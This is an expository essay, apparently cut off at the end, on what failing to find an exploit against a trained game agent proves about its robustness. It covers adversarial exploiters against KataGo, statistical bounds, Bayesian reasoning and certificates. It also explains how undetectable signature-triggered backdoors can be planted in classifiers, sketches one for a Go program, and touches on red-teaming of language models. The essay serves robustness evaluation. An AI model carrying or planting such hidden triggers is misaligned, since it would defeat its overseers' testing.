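# What failing to find an exploit shows about a trained agent's robustness

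## Exploitability and opponents trained to find weaknesses

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is the most that any opponent could win from it, beyond what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. The idea comes from game theory, and computer poker researchers adopted it to evaluate their programs.

Most evaluations of game-playing programs instead count their results against one another or against people. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that these results depend on which opponents are in the pool, and that they need not produce a consistent ranking, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. So a program can top a ranking and still lose reliably to an opponent outside the pool.

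To look for such an opponent, researchers freeze the trained agent (the target agent) so that it stops learning, then train a new opponent (the exploiter) that is rewarded only for beating it. Papers on Go call the two agents the victim and the adversary. If the exploiter wins consistently, the target agent has a weakness, and the game records show it. If the exploiter fails, either the target agent has no serious weakness or the training missed one, and the results look the same in both cases. A search that ends without an exploit is a null result. What does a null result prove about the target agent, how much should it raise confidence in the agent, and what do the answers depend on?

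### The value of a game and the best response

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each legal move in every situation a player could face. A trained neural network that plays Go defines a strategy in this sense, even though nobody could write the rule out.

Every finite game of this kind has a value. One player can guarantee at least this result on average against any opponent, and a good enough opponent can keep that player from averaging more. University of Alberta's *rock paper scissors*, a page of course notes, works through the arithmetic for rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A player who picks each move a third of the time averages 0 against constant rock, constant paper or constant scissors, and so against any mixture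 of them. Both players can do this, so neither can guarantee more than 0, and the value is 0.

Now suppose that the target agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same move gets these results:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
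| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

Mixing the moves cannot help the opponent, because the average of a mixture lies somewhere between the averages of its parts. Constant paper is therefore a best response, the strategy that does as well as any strategy can against this particular opponent. Exploitability follows directly:

exploitability = (what a best response wins on average) − (what perfect play would win from the same seat)

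Here that is 0.25 − 0, or a quarter of a point per round.

Even in this toy case, a test can miss an agent's weakness. An opponent who plays only rock breaks even and finds nothing. So does an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, since that strategy averages 0 against everybody, including players with obvious habits. A very strong opponent is therefore not necessarily a good exploiter. The best response to the target agent is a terrible strategy in general, because anybody could beat it by playing scissors.

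The subtraction in the formula matters wherever one seat has an advantage. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed the value of several small games, including Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's stones. Its value to the first player is 1.00, meaning that the first player wins every game under perfect play. An exploiter that wins every game moving first therefore hasn't found a weakness in its opponent. Rudolph and colleagues have the best response play half its games in each seat. One seat's value is the negative of the other's, so the two cancel, and exploitability is the average winnings of the best response. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than break even on average. In a game without draws, such as Dark Hex, breaking even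 means winning half the games, so an exploiter with a win rate above 50% has found a weakness.

Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two agents in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker used for research. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other comes from seven rounds of a standard poker-solving algorithm and has an exploitability of 1.01. Although their exploitability is nearly the same, the second agent proved harder to exploit when Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against both. A short search could easily find the first agent's weakness and miss the second's.

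### Why nobody can compute it for Go

In principle, a computer can find a best response mechanically by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each point where the exploiter has a choice, the computer looks up how the target agent would reply to each move and keeps the move with the highest average winnings. In the worst case, though, it has to go through the entire game tree.

Exact exploitability can be computed quickly for small games. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that compute it in about 30 to 90 seconds for each of five games with roughly 6 to 27 million information states (an information state is a situation as one player sees it, without the other's hidden cards or moves). Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points, and Timbers and colleagues cite exact computations for it from 2011. No-limit hold'em, where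 players choose how much to bet, has around 10^160 and Go has about 10^170, which are far too many to go through.

Nobody knows the exploitability of any serious Go program, but it is almost certainly above zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) assume that their target agent has weaknesses, because Go is too complex to play perfectly. They did not know beforehand how serious those weaknesses were or how much work it would take to find one.

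### Training an exploiter

Freezing the target agent makes the search for an exploit practical. When both players learn, each faces an opponent whose strategy keeps changing. If the target's strategy is fixed, its moves become part of the exploiter's environment, and the game turns into a one-player problem. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) formalizes this by folding the target's choices into the rules that determine what happens after each of the exploiter's moves. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward, is designed for this kind of problem. The optimal strategy in the one-player problem is a best response to the target agent.

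Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the exploiter's true average winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. A best response would win at least as much.

Freezing is also fairly realistic. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An attacker of the deployed system therefore faces an opponent that does not adapt.

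In the simplest version of the training loop, the exploiter plays the frozen target agent many times, and a learning algorithm makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Gleave and colleagues used this version on simulated robots, with a positive reward at the end of each game for a win and a negative one for a loss or tie. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A blocker trained in the usual way stopped the runner in 47% of games. The exploiter stopped it in 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it there disrupted the runner's play. When Gleave and colleagues hid the exploiter's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The exploiter had trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the target agent.

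An exploiter that has just begun training can sometimes trip a simulated robot by accident, which gives it a success to learn from, but it loses practically every game against a superhuman Go program. Wang and colleagues therefore needed a more elaborate training method to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their exploiter played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Before each move, the exploiter searched ahead, as Go programs do, and used KataGo's own neural network to predict the opponent's replies. This required being able to run the network on any position, but the exploiter could not read the network's weights.

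The exploiter's search uses a simplified model of the target agent. In play, KataGo examines many positions before each move. The number it examines is its number of visits, and more visits make it stronger. Simulating this process inside the exploiter's search would multiply the computation by the target agent's number of visits, so the version that needs less computation assumes that the target agent plays its network's first suggestion without searching.

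An untrained exploiter has little chance of beating a strong agent, so Wang and colleagues started theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it up, first to later versions and then to versions with more visits. Timbers and colleagues did something similar with a copy of the Go program AlphaZero, starting with a target that searched one position per move and increasing this in steps to 800. This schedule substantially raised their estimate of exploitability. The final target was the same with or without it, so the increase came from a better search for exploits. Each of their experiments needed roughly 128 specialised chips just to generate the games.

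*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training small exploiters against frozen copies from different stages of its training. The exploiters won about 1.0 per round against a copy with 10,000 steps of training, and less and less against later copies. The paper argues that a compact network would be enough because a frozen opponent makes the problem stationary, but a stationary problem can still be hard. The falling winnings could mean that Solly had become more robust, or that its remaining weaknesses had become too subtle for a small network to learn.

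Finding an exploit does not raise the same doubt. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an exploiter to convergence against each of several agents. The exploiter won more than half its games against every agent, with success rates of 0.96 and 0.91 on the two sides of the game against one of them. The paper concluded that none of the agents was close to perfect play, and for agents beaten that badly, the exploiter's own limitations could not undermine this conclusion.

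### What "no exploit found" can mean

People use "failing to find an exploit" for situations that have little in common. One is a failed replay, in which an exploiter that beat an earlier version of the agent loses to the current version. This often happens after a developer patches a known flaw. After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against their first exploiter, that exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, but running the same training method again produced a different exploiter that won. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that further training raised an old exploiter's win rate against a newer KataGo from 0% to 92%. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same thing with their robots. A failed replay shows that the agent can now handle one particular opponent, but it is weak evidence about the best response to the current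 agent, because nobody has looked for one.

A lack of reported exploits is a different situation, because there is no search to examine. KataGo came out in 2019, and Go enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly as a sparring partner and for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaws they later found. But most of those players wanted to learn from the program or enjoy a game, and it is unknown how many seriously tried to break it and gave up without telling anyone.

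Then there is the failed fresh attack: somebody trains a new exploiter against the current agent, and it does not get ahead. This is the only one of these situations in which anyone has gone looking for the current agent's own weaknesses, and it is easy to read too much into it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained one language model against a frozen copy of another in a bargaining game, and it learned to take advantage of its opponent. A further exploiter, trained against an agent that the researchers had built to be robust, learned to cooperate instead, and they wrote that it "cannot exploit" that agent. What they had observed was that it did not. (The game is not zero-sum, so cooperation may well be the best response there, and their earlier success against ordinary models does make this failure more telling than most.)

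Other newly trained attacks have failed for reasons unrelated to the target agent. In a sumo game, one of Gleave and colleagues' exploiters won only 45% of the time, less often than an ordinary opponent did against the same agent, so it cannot have been a best response. Tseng and colleagues trained nine exploiters in succession, each against a newly hardened Go program, and three of them did poorly. Because a later exploiter beat those same programs, they think training had settled on a mediocre strategy that no small change would improve.

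In both cases the failure could be compared with something, an ordinary opponent in one and a later exploiter in the other. Usually there is only the failure and a description of the attack budget, meaning the compute, time, access and number of attempts available to the search. Readers most need to know whether that budget would have been enough to find a weakness if there had been one, and they can't determine this from the win rate alone.

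## Why a failed search proves no upper limit on exploitability

An exploiter's win rate can prove that a target agent has a weakness, but not that the agent has none, or even that its weaknesses are small, however long the exploiter trained and however badly it lost.

### The inequality

Let u(e) be what an exploiter e truly averages per game against the frozen target agent, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the seats shared equally, the target agent's exploitability, E, is what a best response averages. The rest follows in three steps:

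1. By definition, a best response does at least as well against this target agent as any other strategy.
2. The exploiter is a strategy, whatever method produced it.
3. Therefore E ≥ u(e).

An exploiter that wins 80% of its games averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the target agent's exploitability E is at least 0.6. If the exploiter wins only 30%, the same calculation gives E ≥ −0.4, and if it loses every game, E ≥ −1. These last two bounds are true but useless. E cannot be negative anyway, since an opponent can always play perfectly and average at least 0 against any agent. Even after a thousand losses, E could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, as it could before the first game.

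A failed search does measure something, though less than people tend to assume. A training procedure has a particular network, learning rule, starting point and length, and it can produce only some of the strategies that exist. If R stands for the strategies within its reach, then

u(e) ≤ (the most that any strategy in R averages) ≤ E

At best, the search finds the strategy that does best against the agent among those in R, the set of strategies this procedure can reach. It may not find even that one, since training can settle on a poor member of R.

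A search that can produce only mixtures of rock and scissors cannot find an exploit against the rock-paper-scissors player from the previous section. Neither move beats this player on average, so no mixture of the two does. Even a perfect search of these mixtures would miss constant paper, which wins an average of a quarter of a point per round.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) write this gap as an equation in *Virtual Double Oracle*. They study training methods that keep a growing list of strategies for each player. Exploitability in the full game equals exploitability against the strategies on the lists plus a remainder, which is what the players could gain by using strategies not on the lists. The remainder is never negative, and measuring it requires an exact best response.

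One design choice can greatly change how well a search exploits an agent. Wang and colleagues ran their first exploiter against KataGo playing with 8 visits. The exploiter won 15% of games when its own search assumed that KataGo would play without searching, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search in full. The trained exploiter network and the target were the same both times. A team with only enough compute for the less demanding search would have recorded a failure.

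### What a confidence interval covers

Zero wins in a long run of games looks like strong statistical evidence, and an interval can be computed for it. Suppose that the exploiter's true win rate is p and that the games are independent. The chance of losing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

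Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 0 wins in 1,000 games, the rule gives 0.3%, which matches the exact formula. For 0 wins in 50 games, it gives 6%, and the exact figure is 5.8%.

Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends the rule but warns that zero events do not show that a drug is free of the effect, and that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. The limit from a drug trial carries over to future patients if they resemble the patients in the trial. The limit from a run of Go games applies only to play between the two fixed programs, and a developer who wants to win will enter a program that differs from the exploiter that lost.

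The 0.3% is therefore an upper limit only on that exploiter's win rate. Playing more games would lower the limit, to 0.0003% after a million straight losses, but the limit would still apply only to that exploiter.

The exploiter that lost all 1,000 games to the defended version of KataGo has an upper limit of 0.3% on its true win rate. The next exploiter, which Wang and colleagues trained against the defended version itself, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. The same calculation, applied to its losses, puts its true win rate above 99.7%. Both limits are correct because each applies only to the exploiter tested. Treating 0.3% as a limit for all opponents of the defended KataGo would have been wrong by almost 100 percentage points.

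After Wang and colleagues published their attack, KataGo's developers added positions from it to the program's training. The exploiter then won none of 50 games against a newer network playing with 32 visits, which puts its win rate below 5.8%. Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, a much stronger setting.

Strictly, a 47% win rate doesn't prove any exploitability, because it is less than half and gives only E ≥ −0.06. The case for calling it a weakness is that the wins depend on the same blunder as before, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. The inequality is therefore a demanding test for the exploiter, because an agent can make errors that no perfect player would make and still win just over half its games against the opponent that provokes them.

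### Weaknesses that no practical search could find

For some target agents, no practical search is good enough for its failure to prove an upper limit on exploitability. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. A dishonest company could return a program with a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The researchers show that testing for such a backdoor can be hopeless.

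One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, it sets the output. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier is as accurate as before. Without the secret key, no efficient search can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the searcher can read the code and notices the checker.

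This construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on it. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. A search through every possible input would find the backdoor, but it would take too long to be practical.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the network's weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These constructions cover networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and they need stronger assumptions. One assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other, for a different type of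 network, assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve. It is an open question whether such backdoors could survive ordinary training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights.

Even if a training method produced classifiers that nobody could fool with small changes to the input, someone could still make a backdoored copy of such a classifier. Every input would then have a nearby input that the copy gets wrong. No efficient algorithm could tell the copy from the original, so every efficient robustness test would give the same result on both.

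The signature trick is easy to adapt to games, though Goldwasser and colleagues don't discuss them. A Go board has 361 points, so a single move can encode about eight bits, and a signature of a few hundred bits would fit into a few dozen moves. A program could play exactly like KataGo unless its opponent's moves spell out a valid signature, in which case it resigns. Its exploitability would be 1, the highest possible, but exploiters trained without the key would get the same results against it as against the ordinary KataGo.

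The theorem concerns a backdoor that someone designed to be unfindable, so it leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces a weakness that hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who comes across a naturally occurring error can potentially use it, while using a backdoor requires its key. A backdoor also works with far smaller changes to the input.

Accidental weaknesses can also be hard to find. Wang and colleagues expected self-play, in which a program trains against itself, to have already found and removed KataGo's easy exploits. If so, the remaining weaknesses are ones that self-play is bad at finding, and an exploiter trained by a similar method may miss them too.

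The backdoor result rules out a general theorem of the form "if a search with this budget fails, exploitability is below that number". Any such claim needs an extra assumption about where the target agent came from and what weaknesses it is likely to have. That assumption may be reasonable for a program with honest developers, but the failed search does not establish it.

### What would give an upper limit

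An upper limit on exploitability has to hold for every strategy the opponent could use, including ones nobody has tried. The most direct way to prove one is to compute an exact best response, which is infeasible for Go.

Another way is to go through only part of the game and assume the worst about the rest. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, call the result a certificate. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. In a two-player zero-sum game, both strategies in such a pair have zero exploitability.) The method works like this:

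1. Explore part of the game tree. Wherever exploration stops, write down the lowest and highest payoffs that could still follow.
2. Fix the strategies to be certified.
3. Compute the best response to each one, on the assumption that every unexplored branch pays the responding player the highest amount written down for it.

The real best response can't win more than this optimistic one, so its winnings give an upper limit on exploitability. A trained exploiter's winnings give no such limit, because a line of play it never discovers adds nothing to them. A certificate treats that same line as a possible large loss for the agent until somebody checks it.

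The time needed to check a certificate is proportional to the certificate's size, however large the game. In games without chance or hidden information, the certificate can be quite small. To show that one player's strategy is safe, it has to include every move the opponent might make, but only the strategy's one reply to each. The tree therefore branches only on the opponent's moves, which reduces N final positions to roughly the square root of N.

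Hidden information makes certificates bigger, because good strategies have to choose among moves at random and the certificate must cover every move they might choose. Zhang and Sandholm computed certificates of exactly zero exploitability for several small games, including Leduc poker. Most of the games were versions of Goofspiel, in which two players bid for a series of prizes and can use each bid only once.

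| Game | Positions in the game tree | Positions in the certificate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes, no hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 4,438 | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 171,343 | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 prizes in random order, hidden bids | 8,530,656 | 1,388,172 | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 card ranks | 3,578,472 | 105,769 | 3.0% |

The Leduc game is infinite because players may keep raising forever, so its total in the table counts at most 12 raises in a row. The certificate is still exact for the infinite game, because the search never needed to go past 12 consecutive raises.

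Small certificates do not always exist. Zhang and Sandholm describe a repeated coin-matching game in which one player sees the other's past choices and the other sees nothing. Even an approximate certificate for this game must contain nearly the whole game tree. Even when a small certificate exists, finding it can be very slow, because a search with no hint about where to look may reach the decisive line of play last.

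Taking the square root doesn't help enough in Go, because the square root of 10^170 is still 10^85. Certifying an existing agent faces a further obstacle, because Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm keeps the certificate small by choosing well which strategies to certify. They leave open how to build the smallest certificate for a strategy supplied by someone else, such as a trained network.

Their follow-up, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), handles games that a program can only play from the beginning, without jumping to chosen positions. The simulator must still list the legal moves and give correct limits on what each player could win from each position. The certificates hold with high probability, since the program has to estimate the odds of chance events, such as the deal of the cards, by playing. This confidence statement does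 apply to exploitability, because the program samples chance events, whose odds are the same whoever is playing, and accounts for the opponent's choices by calculation.

The way an agent learned can also give an upper limit on its exploitability. Regret is the difference between what a player earned over T rounds of training and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opposing play. If two players learn against each other in a zero-sum game, their earnings cancel when the two regrets are added, leaving the total that best responses would win over T rounds against the players' average strategies. Dividing by T gives the combined exploitability of the two average strategies, so a proof that regret stays low also proves that exploitability stays low, without training an exploiter.

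Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki quote the standard guarantee for one learning rule, which shifts weight towards strategies that have done well. With K strategies and payoffs between −1 and 1, regret after T rounds is at most √(2T ln K). In rock-paper-scissors, where K is 3, each player's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 148 points, so the combined exploitability of the two average strategies is at most about 0.03 points per round.

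For a game like Go, K is the number of complete plans that name a move for every position. Go has some 10^170 positions, so ln K is at least about that large, and the guarantee gives no useful limit until training has run for more than about 10^170 rounds. Methods that keep a short list of strategies avoid this by measuring regret only against the list, so strategies outside it again go unmeasured. The new bound that Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki prove for their own method also measures regret only against such a list, and turning it into a limit for the full game requires an exact best response at the end.

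There is no such proof for the neural-network programs that play Go. Wang and colleagues' exploiters beat KataGo, even though there was reason to hope it would be robust because, as they note, idealized forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy. According to Zhang and Sandholm, deep reinforcement learning lacks guarantees of low exploitability "even with infinite samples and computation".

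Goldwasser and colleagues analyse another defence, for image classifiers and similar programs, that runs the classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added and averages the answers. Two inputs that are close together then get nearly the same answer, however the classifier was made and whatever backdoor it contains. The guarantee covers changes up to a chosen size, and choosing a larger size lowers accuracy. It has no obvious counterpart in Go, where the opponent may play any legal move.

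### Giving the exploiter extra powers

Testers sometimes hope to make up for an imperfect search by giving the exploiter an advantage that no real opponent would have, such as a view of the other player's cards. If E⁺ is the most that this exploiter could win, then E ≤ E⁺, because the exploiter can always ignore the extra information. Computing E⁺ exactly and finding it small would therefore prove that E is small.

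A learned exploiter's winnings are only a lower bound on E⁺, just as an ordinary exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on E. E is at most E⁺, but a lower bound on E⁺ doesn't show how large E is. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the other player's move before choosing can win every round, so E⁺ is 1 for every player. A badly trained exploiter with the same view might only break even.

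The advantage also makes a successful exploit hard to interpret, because the exploiter may be winning through the extra information. *Approximate Exploitability* avoids this in poker by having the exploiter search over the hands the opponent might hold, given how the opponent plays, without using the actual hand. Extra help during training does not have this drawback. Wang and colleagues let their exploiter run KataGo's network on any position, but in the games it could only place stones or pass, so its wins are valid evidence of a weakness.

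With either kind of help, the tester needs to know how far the learned exploiter fell short of the best it could have done. Suppose that seeing the cards adds 0.5 per game to a perfect exploiter's score, and that the trained exploiter, which also sees them, scores 0.8 less than that perfect exploiter. Its average score would then be 0.3 below the target agent's true exploitability, so an agent that could be beaten by 0.3 per game would appear to break even.

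## How far a failed search should change belief

A failed search can lower the probability that an exploit exists, but it doesn't prove an upper limit on exploitability. The size of the reduction depends on how probable an exploit seemed beforehand and how good the search was at finding one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule for a null result

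Let P be the probability, before the search, that an exploit of some stated size exists, such as one that wins more than half its games. Let d be the detection power of the search, the probability that it finds such an exploit if there is one. Assume for now that the search raises no false alarms. A null result can then come about in two ways. Either an exploit exists and the search missed it, which has probability P(1 − d), or no exploit exists, which has probability 1 − P. After a null result, the probability that an exploit exists is therefore

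P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

Suppose someone is 80% sure that an exploit exists, and then a search fails to find one. If the search had a 50% chance of finding an existing exploit, the null result lowers their confidence to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. If the search had a 90% chance, their confidence falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 29%. If the search had no chance, their confidence stays at 80%, however much effort went into it.

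The rule is simpler in odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and a null result multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by 1 − d. This makes it easy to work out how many failed searches it takes to reach a given level of confidence.

Ecologists have the same problem when they want to declare a species absent from a pond where nobody has seen it. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of amphibians in the south of France, uses a formula for how many visits without a sighting are required, which is the odds rule solved for the number of visits. By the same formula, lowering the probability that an exploit exists from 0.8 to 0.05 takes two independent failures at d = 0.9, seven at d = 0.5 and 42 at d = 0.1.

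The ecologists set P to the share of 122 ponds with a recent report of the species in a regional database of more than 50,000 observations. No such database exists for game-playing agents, and the closest substitute is the record of earlier attacks. Tseng and colleagues beat Go programs hardened in three different ways, which is a reason to start with a high P for the next hardened program.

### What detection power depends on

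Suppose that a target agent has a single flaw, which an exploiter can reach only by playing one particular sequence of ten moves, with three choices at each move. There are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences. An exploiter that plays at random finds the right one with probability

d = 1 − (1 − 1/59,049)^(number of games)

If an exploit exists, the search has a 16% chance of finding it in 10,000 games and an 82% chance in 100,000. For someone who initially gave an exploit a probability of 0.5, a failed search lowers that probability only to 0.46 after 10,000 games, but to 0.16 after 100,000.

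The number of games played means little without the length of the sequence needed to expose the flaw. If the flaw needed twenty moves, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences, and 100,000 random games would have a 0.003% chance of finding the right one. Feedback matters as much as length. If the target agent always replied in the same way and the exploiter could tell after each move whether it was on the right path, the exploiter would need at most 30 games to find a ten-move sequence, three for each move. Wang and colleagues' schedule of increasingly strong opponents helps partly by providing early feedback. A search therefore has a separate detection power for each kind of weakness, and a claimed value of d is meaningless unless the kind is specified.

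Detection power is also easy to confuse with the probability that nothing is there after a failed search. *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* calculates how many visits to a site surveyors need for "95% confidence of absence". With about 95 sheets for snakes to shelter under, a visit to a site where snakes live finds them a third of the time, and seven visits are enough. With 10 sheets, a visit finds them 19% of the time, and surveyors need 15 visits. The 95% is the chance that the visits would have found a snake if there were any. Somebody who was 80% sure beforehand that snakes lived there should still think there is a 17% chance that they do after all the visits find none.

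### Repeated failures with a common cause

If each search has a 0.5 chance of finding an exploit that exists (d = 0.5), two independent failures lower the odds that one exists from 4:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. But if the second search was bound to fail for the same reason as the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.67, its value after the first failure.

Real searches usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the training method cannot find this kind of exploit at all, and that otherwise each run finds it five times out of six. One run still has a detection power of 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, but repeating it helps much less:

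| Failed runs | Runs independent | 40% chance that the method is blind | Runs always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

*Probability that an exploit exists, starting from 0.8, with a detection power of 0.5 for a single run.*

If a search might have a blind spot, repeating it any number of times cannot take the probability below 0.61. Wang and colleagues' simpler search, which did not account for KataGo's own search, won far fewer games than the full version. Restarting it with new random seeds would not have removed that handicap.

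Field biologists also have to judge what a failed search shows. *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders* examined how often surveyors with nets find the larvae of a rare salamander. Six surveys in one year had a median detection probability of 99%. But in a drought year, the larvae are nearly impossible to find in any survey. The lower bound on the detection probability stayed below 90% even after ten surveys in one year, so the surveyors needed to return in other years.

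The hunt for the wreck of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, shows how much a common cause can set back a search. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked a team of analysts for a map of where it was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe their method in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. They drew 75,000 possible positions, estimated for each how likely the past searches were to have missed a wreck there, and reweighted the positions with Bayes' rule.

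One of those searches had used ships to listen for the two acoustic beacons attached to the flight recorders. Stone and colleagues put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8, and the chance that the ships would hear a working beacon within range at 0.9. The probability that the ships would detect at least one beacon was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. The analysts used a weighted average of 0.77.

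The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, and it gave no signal even when they connected it to a fully charged battery. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash, in which case the search's detection power was zero. The analysts had already doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. The search that used their analysis found the wreck within a week.

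Stone and colleagues had been more cautious about an earlier failure. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, which seemed implausible given how good the search should have been. They therefore assigned a 70% probability to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. A tester can do the same with a failed exploiter. If there is a 10% chance that a bug stopped the exploiter from learning, the detection power is at most 0.9, no matter how long the exploiter trained.

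### Choosing a hypothesis that a search can test

"No exploit exists" is a poor hypothesis to test for a chess or Go program, because it is almost certainly false before anyone starts. Researchers at the University of Alberta (2024) note that no human or computer knows what perfect play is in the opening and middle game. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), the best chess engines still get stronger with each season of their main computer championship, and last season's engine can't have been perfect if this season's can beat it. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes particular chess positions in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, has trouble finding the winning move. (Such a position leads to an exploit only if an opponent can steer the game into it.)

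If P is 0.999, a null result at d = 0.9 lowers it only to 0.99. Even that drop is too large, because a detection power of 0.9 for every weakness, including the most obscure, is implausible.

*Othello is Solved* (2023) presents an Othello program that never loses. It looks up its moves in a table of solved positions while more than 36 squares are empty, then hands over to an existing engine that can play the rest perfectly. The hypothesis that no opponent can beat this program is reasonable, but its support comes from calculation, not from failed attacks.

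For Go and chess, a better hypothesis is "no exploit can be found with less than B compute". It can be true of an imperfect program, and if it is false, a search using about B compute has a decent chance of refuting it. By one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions, an agent is more robust the more compute it takes to train an exploiter that beats it.

Suppose that somebody is sure a program has a weakness but unsure how much it would cost to find, and that a search costing 10 units then fails:

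| Cost of the cheapest exploit | Probability before | Power of the search | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 unit | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1 to 10 units | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Over 10 units | 0.30 | 0 | 0.63 |

The probabilities still add up to 1, just as the missing aircraft was certain to be somewhere in the ocean. The failed search has moved probability from exploits that take little effort to ones that take more, so the probability that no exploit takes less than 10 units of effort has risen from 0.30 to 0.63. This helps a developer who is worried about hobbyists, but not one who is worried about an attacker who can put in 100 units.

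The effort needed to find an exploit depends on which methods are available. If somebody invents a better way of training exploiters, exploits take less effort to find even though the program hasn't changed, so a result of this kind goes out of date.

### False alarms and discrimination

The discussion so far assumes that a search can miss an exploit but never report one that doesn't exist. This is nearly true in Go, because the rules determine who won. It is much less true of red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system fail and somebody has to judge whether they succeeded.

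*Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks on a language model. Most of them turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that keyword-based scoring programs flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. At those rates, if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, only about 3% of flagged responses are real successes.

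False alarms also change what a null result is worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out in a single-author preprint. Let q1 be the probability that one trial of a testing procedure produces a harmful response from a model with unacceptable risk, and let q0 be the same probability for a model with acceptable risk. If n independent trials all come back clean, the odds that the risk is unacceptable get multiplied by

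[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

When q0 is zero and n is 1, this is the earlier factor 1 − d. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the underlying bound is the rule of three.

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. These are made-up rates to show how the formula behaves:

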